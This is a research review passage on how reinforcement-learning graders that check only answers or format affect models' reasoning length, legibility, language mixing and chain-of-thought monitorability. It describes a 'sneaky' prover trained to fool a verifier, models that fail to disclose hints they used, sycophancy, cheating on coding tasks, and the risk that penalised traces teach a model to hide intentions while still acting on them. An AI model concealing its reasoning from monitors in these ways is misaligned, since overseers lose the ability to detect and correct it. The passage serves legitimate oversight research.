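*InftyThink+* (2026) describes a model that reasons in rounds and writes a summary at the end of each, which a program inserts into the next prompt. If the model breaks the format, the program can't build the next prompt, so the attempt ends and the model usually gets almost no reward. A separate format reward would add little, and the researchers argue that it could lead the model to focus on matching the template instead of reasoning better. Because the task can't continue without readable summaries, the model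 has a stronger incentive to write them than a bonus for using the right tags would provide.

### When a rigid answer format backfires

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that requiring a model to box its answer can be harmful, even though the model can write as much as it likes before the box. They trained base models on mathematics problems under two rewards. The default gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the format. The strict alternative gave −1 to any response without the required box.

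Llama-3.1-8B, which was poor at following instructions, collapsed under the strict reward. Its responses quickly became longer, but it didn't get better at the problems. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the beginning and did well at first, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. These models had no separate reasoning trace, so the reasoning that became shorter was in the response itself.

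Zeng and colleagues argue that a strict format reward penalises exploration, because a weak model loses credit for many correct solutions before it has learned to format them. The size of the penalty makes this worse. If a wrong answer in a box still scored 0, a correct answer without a box scored lower, so early in training the reward favoured presentation over correctness.

That account fits Llama better than Qwen. A model that already uses the box loses little reward under a rule requiring it, so the late shortening needs another explanation. The comparison is weak evidence that the strict reward selected against explaining, because it covers only two models and requiring a box doesn't penalise explanation outside it.

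Length is also an unreliable measure of reasoning, as Zeng and colleagues' other results show. Under the default reward, responses grew longer in nine of the ten models they trained. As Mistral-Small-24B's responses grew longer, the share that checked an answer or backtracked rose from almost none to about half. Most of the Qwen-2.5 models wrote longer responses with no such increase. Mistral-7B often kept writing until it reached the length limit, and much of its output was gibberish in a mixture of languages.

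The contrast with Sanyal and colleagues' results is largely due to what each format required. Their strict template required a reasoning trace, so a model had to write one to get the full reward. A model could meet the box requirement without showing any reasoning, and for a model that struggled to comply, the requirement only added another way to lose points.

### Rewarding the format and ignoring the answer

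Some experiments reward format alone. Their results differ sharply, and the difference seems to depend on what the model could already do.

In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The researcher prompted it to solve each problem step by step and put the answer in tags. One run rewarded only the tags, one rewarded any response containing the correct number, and one combined the two, with 70% of the weight on accuracy.

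| Reward | Responses with correct tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The tags-only run lost almost all its accuracy, most of it by step 20, when 97% of responses had the right tags and accuracy had fallen to 6%. The researcher notes that once every response complies, they all get the same reward and the model stops learning. This explains why accuracy never recovered, but not why it fell while compliance was still rising. A model that skipped the arithmetic and guessed a number inside the tags would get full marks. But the experiment recorded only format and accuracy, so it can't confirm that the model had stopped writing out its working.

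The run with the combined reward avoided the problem and ended with nearly the same accuracy as the run that ignored tags. A format reward was harmful on its own but did little harm when most of the reward was for correctness.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got the opposite result when they rewarded models for presenting mathematical solutions in a valid form, without checking whether the answers were correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from an average of 36.6% to 51.6% on three sets of competition and textbook-style problems. The same model reached 53.0% when rewarded for correct answers. The two runs were almost indistinguishable for about the first 15 steps, but the format-only run barely improved over the next 100.

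Xin and colleagues conclude that early training mostly teaches a model to present solutions properly, and that it draws out mathematical ability the model already had. Their other models support a weaker version of this claim, because they learned more from a reward for correct answers than from the format reward. A Llama-based model rose from 18.7% to 30.4% with the format reward and to 38.7% with the reward for correct answers. Mathstral, a Mistral model for mathematics, rose from 23.6% to 27.7% with the format reward and to 32.9% with the reward for correct answers.

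Some of the apparent gain in accuracy probably comes from the grader and not the model. Before training, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 1.0% on MATH500 problems in Xin and colleagues' tests but 19.4% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. The model was the same, but the teams used different prompts and settings, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect a difference in mathematical knowledge. When a starting score is as low as 1.0%, much of the improvement after training may come from the model giving answers in a form the grader can find.

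To push beyond the plateau, Xin and colleagues added a reward for length. Let *x* be the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, and let *p* be the preferred fraction, normally 0.5:

length reward = 1 − (1 − *x*/*p*)², if *x* ≤ *p*

length reward = 1 − 2 × ((*x* − *p*)/(1 − *p*))², if *x* > *p*

The maximum length was 3,072 tokens, so the reward peaked at 1,536. A response in the right format earned 2 points in total at 1,536 tokens, about 1.35 at 300 and 0 at 3,072. A response in the wrong format could not earn more than 0 at any length.

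With this addition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 56.8%, outperforming the run trained on correct answers. The Llama-based model reached 35.7%, still below its counterpart trained on correct answers. Varying the preferred length between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum made little difference, but when Xin and colleagues set it to 0.1, responses shrank throughout training.

This grader would count as strict because a badly formatted response gets no reward, but it rewards moderately long solutions, so a format reward doesn't have to favour bare answers. It doesn't favour good explanations either, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the extra text is true or useful to a reader.

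### Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

The same small 2026 experiment tested whether the program that reads answers most accurately is also the best one to train with. It compared three programs. A strict one looked only inside the answer tags, a second took the last number in the response, and a lenient one accepted any response that contained the correct number.

The researcher first compared their verdicts with those of a language model on 500 responses from the untrained model, 140 of which were correct. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the reader accepts. A perfect reader scores 1.

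| Answer reader | Correct answers accepted (of 140) | Wrong answers accepted (of 360) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tags only | 44 | 2 | 0.473 |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 0.938 |
| Number anywhere | 135 | 57 | 0.813 |

The strict reader missed more than two thirds of the correct answers, usually because the model hadn't used the tags. Yet the model trained with it scored highest on a final test, at 0.480. The untrained model and the one trained with the lenient reader both scored 0.460. The model trained with the last-number reader, the most accurate of the three readers, scored 0.320.

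The ranking is weak evidence. The test had only 50 problems, and the model trained with the strict reader beat the untrained model by one. Each model was trained only once. In the final test, the models always chose the most probable next token, whereas in training they picked tokens partly at random. When the researcher measured accuracy with random sampling, the model trained with the strict reader came last of the three, at 0.282, and the one trained with the lenient reader came first, at 0.343. The last-number reader didn't produce the best model under either method, so the experiment gives some reason to doubt that the most accurate reader is always the best reward, but no reason to prefer a strict one.

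During training with the strict reader, the model's reported score rose from 0.100 to 0.270, mostly because it learned to put its answers in the required tags. The share of responses with correct tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while arithmetic accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, rose only from about 0.265 to 0.282. This is the milder of the two outcomes described in the previous section, in which a model that loses reward over its format learns the format. The experiment did not measure whether the model's explanations also changed.

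### Letting a model decide whether to think

A long trace on an easy question wastes time and money, so developers may want to make the trace optional. One approach, used in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, is to build a model with two modes and let the prompt choose between them. Including an empty, already closed thinking section in the prompt switches thinking off, so the model goes straight to its visible response.

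Both modes use the same network, but switching thinking off can greatly reduce accuracy on hard problems. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 90 AIME problems. It solved 74% with thinking on and 17% with thinking off. The model still had the ability, however. When Zhu and colleagues blocked the small group of components that attended most to the empty section, the model's internal activity moved most of the way back towards its thinking mode, although the prompt hadn't changed.

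The researchers then trained the model with thinking off, rewarding it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and the visible responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "actually", became ten times as common. Without a thinking trace, the model had begun to do the same kind of reasoning in its visible response. Two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same way, though less strongly.

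Length and vocabulary could have changed for other reasons, so Zhu and colleagues edited the model's activations directly. They identified a small part of the activations that differed between the two modes and replaced its values in the trained model with those from the original. This removed 75% of the accuracy gain and cut the average response from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. When they instead tripled the changes that training had made, about half of the responses contained a closing tag for a thinking section that the model had never opened.

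Nothing in the reward referred to thinking. But among responses to the same question, the correct ones resembled the model's thinking mode slightly more than the wrong ones did, so each update that favoured correct responses also favoured visible reasoning. Sanyal and colleagues found the reverse, and a difference in difficulty may be part of the explanation, since full written working helps far more on AIME problems than on GSM8K. The text that came back was a model's working, with its hesitations and repeated checks, and not necessarily an explanation a user would want to read.

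Another approach is to train a single model to decide for itself whether to think, as in *Think or Not?* (2025), which concerns models that handle images as well as text. The paper compares two versions of a model that operates an Android phone. After reinforcement learning, the version that had to think before each action was right 74% of the time, against 58% for the version that acted directly, and its outputs were about three times as long. The required format kept the reasoning trace in place but didn't stop it from getting shorter, as reinforcement learning roughly halved the length of that version's outputs while its accuracy improved.

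*SAIL-RL* (2025) makes the decision part of the reward. The grader scores whether the model was right to think or to skip thinking, whether any thinking was sound, and whether the answer was correct. It multiplies the three scores before adding a share for format:

total = α × (decision × thinking × answer) + (1 − α) × format

If α is 0.9, a model that skips the trace on a complex problem and guesses correctly scores 0.1, while one that reasons soundly to the same answer scores 1. Empty or irrelevant reasoning also reduces the product to zero. A model therefore can't skip the trace on a complex problem and still earn full reward, as it could under Sanyal and colleagues' permissive reward, which valued an answer equally with or without a trace. However, this method needs a judge to decide whether a problem required reasoning and whether the reasoning was good, and the judge's mistakes become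 part of the training signal.

### Does exact match remove explanation?

Exact match on the whole response should suppress explanation more directly than the other graders in the previous section. The closest evidence comes from classification, where the answer is a short label. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes training a model to name what is in an image. The reward is 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, and the prompt tells the model to "directly output the answer". The researchers report that the strict comparison discourages unnecessary reasoning and produces much shorter outputs than training with a thinking section.

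The researchers removed the thinking section on purpose, because earlier work had suggested that models, especially small ones, can classify images better without a reasoning trace. The outputs are short, as expected from the arithmetic in the previous section, but the prompt already included an instruction to give only a label, so the effect of the grader can't be separated from the effect of the instruction.

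*GenCLS++* (2025), a paper on text classification, suggests that the task matters too. During reinforcement learning on classification, its researchers saw response length fluctuate and sometimes fall quickly, unlike in mathematics or programming. This happened before they adopted a prompt for direct answers and an exact-match reward, and it helped motivate that change. When reasoning adds little to accuracy, a model can drift towards short answers even if the reward doesn't penalize long ones.

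No published experiment appears to have directly settled whether exact match removes explanation from a model's answers. Such an experiment would train the same model on the same questions and prompt, once with exact match and once with a lenient grader, then measure how much of its reasoning the final answers explained. The comparison of three answer readers came nearest, but it recorded accuracy and tags, not explanation. The claim therefore rests on the reward arithmetic and on training runs in which the developers had asked for bare answers anyway.

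## Does rewarding only correct answers make solutions harder to read?

A grader that checks only the answer neither rewards nor penalises clarity. The best-known evidence that this makes solutions harder to read comes from an OpenAI paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and then asked people to check its work. The model had no separate reasoning trace, so the text that helped it reach an answer was also the explanation people read.

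### Longer, then unintelligible

The starting model, which had learned from mathematical text that included human-written derivations, wrote short, plain solutions. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model used two sentences, one for 3 × 3 = 9 and one for 9 × 5 = 45.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model with a grader that checked only whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. The reward may well have favoured using several methods, since a second method can catch a mistake in the first. It is less clear how unintelligible writing would have helped, and the researchers report no test of whether it did.

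For the main human test, they gave 75 people solutions from different points in training and 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people whose results looked like guessing. An example task shows how tiring even a correct solution can be. To add the weights of five animals and their container, it copies out the whole remaining sum after every addition, then gives the total as "260 ill". (The paper doesn't identify the model that wrote it.)

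People were slower and less accurate when they judged the trained model's solutions, especially on questions the model couldn't solve reliably. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the rate on the less optimised solutions was probably not much above 25%.

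Part of the increase may come from length alone. A person with 45 seconds can finish reading a two-line solution but perhaps not one that works through the problem three times, and participants were warned that they might not have time to read everything. The problems may also have become harder, because Kirchner and colleagues left out those that yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions, and as a model improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong tend to be the harder ones. Neither length nor difficulty explains why the late solutions became unintelligible, but both may have contributed to the "nearly twice" figure, which makes it an uncertain measure of lost clarity.

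### A game between a large model and a small one

To get solutions that a weaker checker could trust, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in a game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Ideally, the prover would write only correct solutions, and the verifier would accept them and reject every incorrect solution, including those that a model similar to the prover had written to fool it. In the main runs, the verifier's base model took about a thousandth as much computation to train as the prover's.

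Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. They prompt the prover to play one of two roles, chosen at random. The "helpful" prompt asks for a detailed explanation of every step. The "sneaky" prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.
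4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers add examples from the new prover to the verifier's training data, reset both models and begin again.

The reward that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for its batch. A solution at or below the average gets −1. Above the average, the reward is the distance from the average, positive if the solution suits the role and negative if it doesn't. In an invented batch, the rewards would be:

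| Solution | Verifier score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover can therefore get a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores low than for a wrong one that it gives a middling score. Kirchner and colleagues chose this design deliberately. Training went less well when they tried a reward that put correctness first. They suspect that the two prover roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

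The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In an early solution to the problem about Shawna's father, it wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father's age. A reader can catch the first mistake without looking at the question, but has to check the question to catch the second.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and considerably more of them were correct. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because the training used no human judgements of clarity. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from a pilot study. Ten people saw solutions from the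 rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The method's results also depended on the size of the verifier. With a verifier ten times smaller, the prover filled its solutions with phrases about "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and gave the ages in the Shawna problem in dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune these extreme cases carefully, so the size limits are approximate.

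### The legibility tax

According to OpenAI, training for checkable solutions with a prover-verifier game achieved half the improvement in accuracy that came from training for correctness alone. This shortfall is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at around 40%.

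Much of this tax may come from the method rather than from clear writing. The same network had to play both roles, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward also penalized correct solutions that a much weaker model rated unconvincing. The same text had to serve as both working and explanation, so the prover couldn't try an idea, abandon it and then write up the version that worked. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that separating the working from the explanation might reduce or remove the tax.

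The comparison also depends on when training stops. A correctness-only model from earlier in training would have been less accurate but easier to read. The researchers knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point, so the 20-point gap is specific to the two models compared and isn't a fixed loss of accuracy from making solutions legible.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee split the work between two models. They first trained a solver, based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, only to get correct answers. They then trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a smaller verifier could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer even when that answer was wrong, but it then lost reward if its version was very convincing. As in the original game, a sneaky counterpart wrote convincing solutions with wrong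 answers.

They measured accuracy on 1,024 primary-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The ordinary game's low score is a less reliable comparison because Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method. They also note that their prover could not reason before writing its proof. That could explain much of the gap, since the translator always had a finished solution to work from.

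Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and their printed examples give some reason to doubt it. In one problem, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator writes that 42 books went out on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same two steps and answers 126. Kim and Lee praise the honest version for getting straight to the point, but it shows the same working as the dishonest one, so a reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

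Readers also can't tell from a translated solution how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, which is much weaker than the usual meaning. They prompt the translator to use the same reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps match. In the cinema question, a translator could turn a lucky guess into a clear argument about two breaks, and the reader would correctly accept 185 without knowing that the solver had guessed.

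This may not matter to a student or an engineer who only needs to check the result. Kirchner and colleagues likewise distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at it. Someone monitoring the solver for misbehaviour would still need its original trace.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained under similar conditions and wrote its reasoning in a separate trace. It was rewarded for accuracy and format, but not for the clarity or language of the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages. Since the model already knew both languages and got the same reward for a correct answer whether it used one or mixed them, outcome-only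 training didn't have to create a new way of writing.

For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning it then added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace with 80 English words out of 100 would earn 0.8 if English was the target language. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward and reported that doing so slightly reduced performance. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

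The stages of R1's development are harder to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero scored 77.9% and the first intermediate version of R1 scored 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of readable examples. Later training raised the score to 74.0% and then 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, however, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and the final R1 only 78.8%. R1's training differed from R1-Zero's in many ways, so neither result isolates the effect of readable reasoning on accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter test is better evidence because it concerned the language reward itself.

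The reward also measures only which language the model writes in, so a string of unrelated English words would get full marks, while a clear argument with one Chinese phrase would get slightly less.

Other work suggests that mixing languages can help a model get answers right. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies outcome-based reinforcement learning as the main trigger for English-Chinese mixing, and finds more mixing on harder questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, models were significantly more accurate when they could mix freely than when the researchers forced them to write in one language. But blocking words as a model writes makes it produce text it normally wouldn't, which could lower accuracy by itself. A model that had learned to reason in one language might lose less accuracy, as DeepSeek's small loss suggests.

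*Think Natively* (2025) concerns training models to reason in the user's language. Removing the language reward also raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. Those answers might be clear to an English speaker, but not to someone who had asked in another language and couldn't read English. A trace that mixes languages may likewise be easy for a bilingual person to follow, and a translation program could help everyone else.

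### Short, compressed, mixed and meaningless text

People use "illegible" for several kinds of writing with different causes. In the cinema question, they might look like this:

| Kind of text | Invented example | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "185" | An easy question, a strict answer format or a length penalty |
| Compressed | "3×55, 2 gaps, 185" | The model does the missing steps silently |
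| Mixed-language | "Two breaks, 不是三个 (not three), so 185" | A multilingual base model and no reward for staying in one language |
| Meaningless | "Breaks breaks marble 185 under" | Drift during training, or a fault in the software running the model |

A compressed reasoning trace can be readable but unhelpful to a weaker reader. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of each trace, asking them to finish the problem each time. A trace scored well if it led the small models to the right answer early and reliably.

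More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, with a correlation of −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adjusting for length barely changed this. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first for accuracy and eleventh for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 also did well on both, so a highly accurate model can still write traces that a weaker model can use. Because the models differ in size, data and training, we can't tell from the correlation what effect outcome-only reward has.

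**Drift** is a gradual move away from ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, come closer to isolating the reward's effect. They trained three small base models on GSM8K in two ways, once by rewarding correct answers and once by having the model imitate worked solutions. Other small models then tried to guess a trace's final answer from part of the trace, without seeing the question.

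Traces from the reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. One trace confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. Qwen showed almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while the other two had to discover new behaviour. Three models are too few to establish that explanation. The comparison also doesn't show that the reward made traces worse than they were at the start, since imitating clear solutions could have improved the other group. Final accuracy was only 23% for Llama and 12% for Gemma, so some of the difficulty may come from muddled arithmetic rather than unusual language.

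The same paper contains a broader theoretical claim, that limiting drift necessarily limits reward. It defines drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output, counting both the trace and the answer:

drift = average over questions of KL(human traces and answers ‖ model's traces and answers)

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only outcomes sets no upper limit on drift, as measured by KL divergence (how differently two sources assign probabilities), while imitating a fixed set of texts does set one. They also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit would allow a higher reward.

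The second proof doesn't establish that keeping traces readable makes a model less accurate. People sometimes give wrong answers, so under this definition a model that never gives one diverges from them, even if its whole trace is in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a human-like trace would lead to a wrong answer, so a correct answer requires either a different trace or words whose meaning has changed. But a different trace could be a new argument in plain English. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

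Meaningless text is the most worrying kind of hard-to-read reasoning for anyone monitoring a model, particularly if it helps the model reach its answer. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A reader commenting on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about such traces, attributes this to drift, since repeating a word is an inefficient code. On this view, the wording survived because nothing in training discouraged it, rather than because it was useful.

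Some of the main evidence for the opposite view comes from Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Sullivan and Koller cite its finding that accuracy fell considerably when the illegible parts of a trace were removed. But the company hosting DeepSeek-R1 seems to have caused much of that model's illegible text. R1 is open, so many companies host it, and a badly configured copy can start producing strings of random words.

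In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment with another host. Both versions collected three responses to each of 100 graduate-level science questions. A language model then scored the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to less readable text.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
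| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The readable copy was also more accurate. On questions where the original traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the first host's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the second's. The gibberish is therefore very unlikely to have been a superior form of reasoning that R1 learned in training.

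Jose accepted that the original results did not support some of the paper's claims, but pointed out that gibberish could still be better than no text, even if it is worse than clear reasoning. The new experiment compared two hosts without removing any text, so it didn't test this. In an earlier test with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, Jose had found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. The evidence that meaningless passages help performance is therefore weak, though the possibility has not been ruled out for every model.

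The scores add to the uncertainty. Jose also reported that the judge gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a later post on attempts to reproduce illegible text in open models, describes further limits of using a language model as the judge. The scale used by Emmons and colleagues gives gibberish and a change of language the same score, so a developer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether to add a language reward, look for drift or check the server.

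## Does outcome-only training make reasoning less faithful or less monitorable?

A reasoning trace can be easy to read and still give a poor account of what determined the answer. Most graders in this section reward a correct final answer, sometimes with a small bonus for format, and none normally checks the trace. Researchers have made opposite predictions about how this grading affects the trace, and their experiments have also produced mixed results, partly because the experiments measure different things.

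### Two predictions

Korbak and colleagues warn that outcome-based training may stop favouring legible text, especially as developers spend more computing power on it. Before reasoning models, language models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or rated, which kept their writing close to human writing. Reasoning models still start with a strong tendency to use words as people do, because they first learn from human text, but a grader that checks only the answer does nothing to maintain that tendency in the reasoning trace.

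The opposing argument is that outcome-only training can keep reasoning monitorable, because a model isn't penalized for writing down a doubt, a plan to cheat or its reliance on a hint if the grader never reads the trace. OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where the model can think whatever it wants without punishment. Korbak and colleagues also make this argument, and compare the trace to the network's activations, which training shapes only through their contribution to the answer. The trace may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. On this view, the main danger is grading the trace, because penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions could teach it to leave them out and still act on them.

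Each prediction needs a further assumption. Even if training doesn't reward clarity, something else has to push the text away from ordinary language. And a model that is free to mention a hint still needs a reason to mention it.

Training can also change an ungraded trace, because the same network writes the trace and the answer, and changes in how it writes answers can carry over to traces. Korbak and colleagues give the example of training answers to look good to a model of human preferences. A strict grader that favours bare answers might make traces terser in the same way, although no experiment in this section tests that. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect. If developers use a monitor to find cheating and then fix the loopholes it reveals, the loopholes that remain from one training run to the next will tend to be those the monitor misses.

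OpenAI lists three more indirect pressures. Limits on time or tokens encourage a model to reason less. A model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers. Random noise in the training updates could also make the reasoning text drift, even if nothing favours the change.

### An early gain, then a plateau

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the effect directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They trained a Claude model on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only outcomes, and used hint tests to measure how often its traces disclosed a hint that had changed its answer.

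The disclosure rate rose quickly at first, with relative increases of 63% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With further training, it levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

These numbers partly support both sides. Training made the model more forthcoming in its traces without anyone grading them, as the private-space argument predicts. But at the plateau, the model still didn't mention the hint in roughly three quarters of the cases where it had used one. A monitor that relied on the model to mention hints would miss most uses of them.

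### OpenAI's two training runs

In December 2025, OpenAI published a much broader set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some are versions of the hint test. Others use problems with only a few possible solution methods and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

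OpenAI used these tests to track monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, so the company concluded that training at that scale did not materially degrade it. It also noted that it had only two runs to go on, and that much larger runs might have a different effect. An average over many tests can also hide poor results on individual ones. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model judges a moral dilemma and may lean towards the user's opinion.

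Across the models OpenAI tested, longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor, and in almost every setting a monitor did far better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI also asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. The traces from these follow-ups helped the monitor considerably more than the answers did, so a user who asked the same question and saw only the answer would learn less than a developer who could also read the trace.

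Longer reasoning is slower and more expensive, which leads to what OpenAI calls the **monitorability tax**. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it may need to write less to solve the same problem. To study this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models across a roughly 100-fold range of compute, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.

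A developer who planned to run a large model with little reasoning could often run a smaller one with more reasoning instead. The smaller model would be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it would need more computation to answer. The tax is this extra computation, or a small loss of capability if the developer doesn't use enough of it to match the larger model. This tax comes from the choice of model and reasoning effort, whereas the legibility tax in the previous section comes from rewarding clearer text. Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model in the family only once, and one medium-sized model departed noticeably from the trend.

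### Gains that depend on the training data

Xiong and colleagues examined whether the early improvement happens in general. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both already wrote long traces. The reward covered only the task and the format:

reward = task score + 0.1 × format score

The format score checked for the thinking tags, and no part of the reward depended on the contents of the trace. Xiong and colleagues trained separate versions on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, and others on mixtures of these. In instruction-following tasks, a model must satisfy explicit constraints that a program can check.

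The table shows the change in g-mean², the 0-to-1 monitorability score, averaged over both models and several kinds of test question. The early gain is the largest improvement over the starting model in the first 300 steps. The late gain is measured from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
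| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The pattern resembles the one Chen and colleagues found, but its strength depends on the data. Training on mathematics moderately improved monitorability early on, but some of that gain later disappeared. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable even on science questions, and much less monitorable on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance. Xiong and colleagues' method exaggerates the contrast between early and late training because it compares later steps with the best of several early scores, which favours a score that is high by chance.

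Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for another 600 on instruction following alone. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the extra stage, and the smaller model at 0.566, compared with 0.420. The extra stage also meant more training, which may account for some of the difference. Still, graders that check explicit constraints on a response seem at least compatible with monitorable traces.

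Greater ability does not explain the gains in monitorability. Performance and monitorability were only weakly and inconsistently related, and instruction-following training made the smaller model more monitorable even though it became considerably worse at other tasks.

### Why the gains may be shallower than they look

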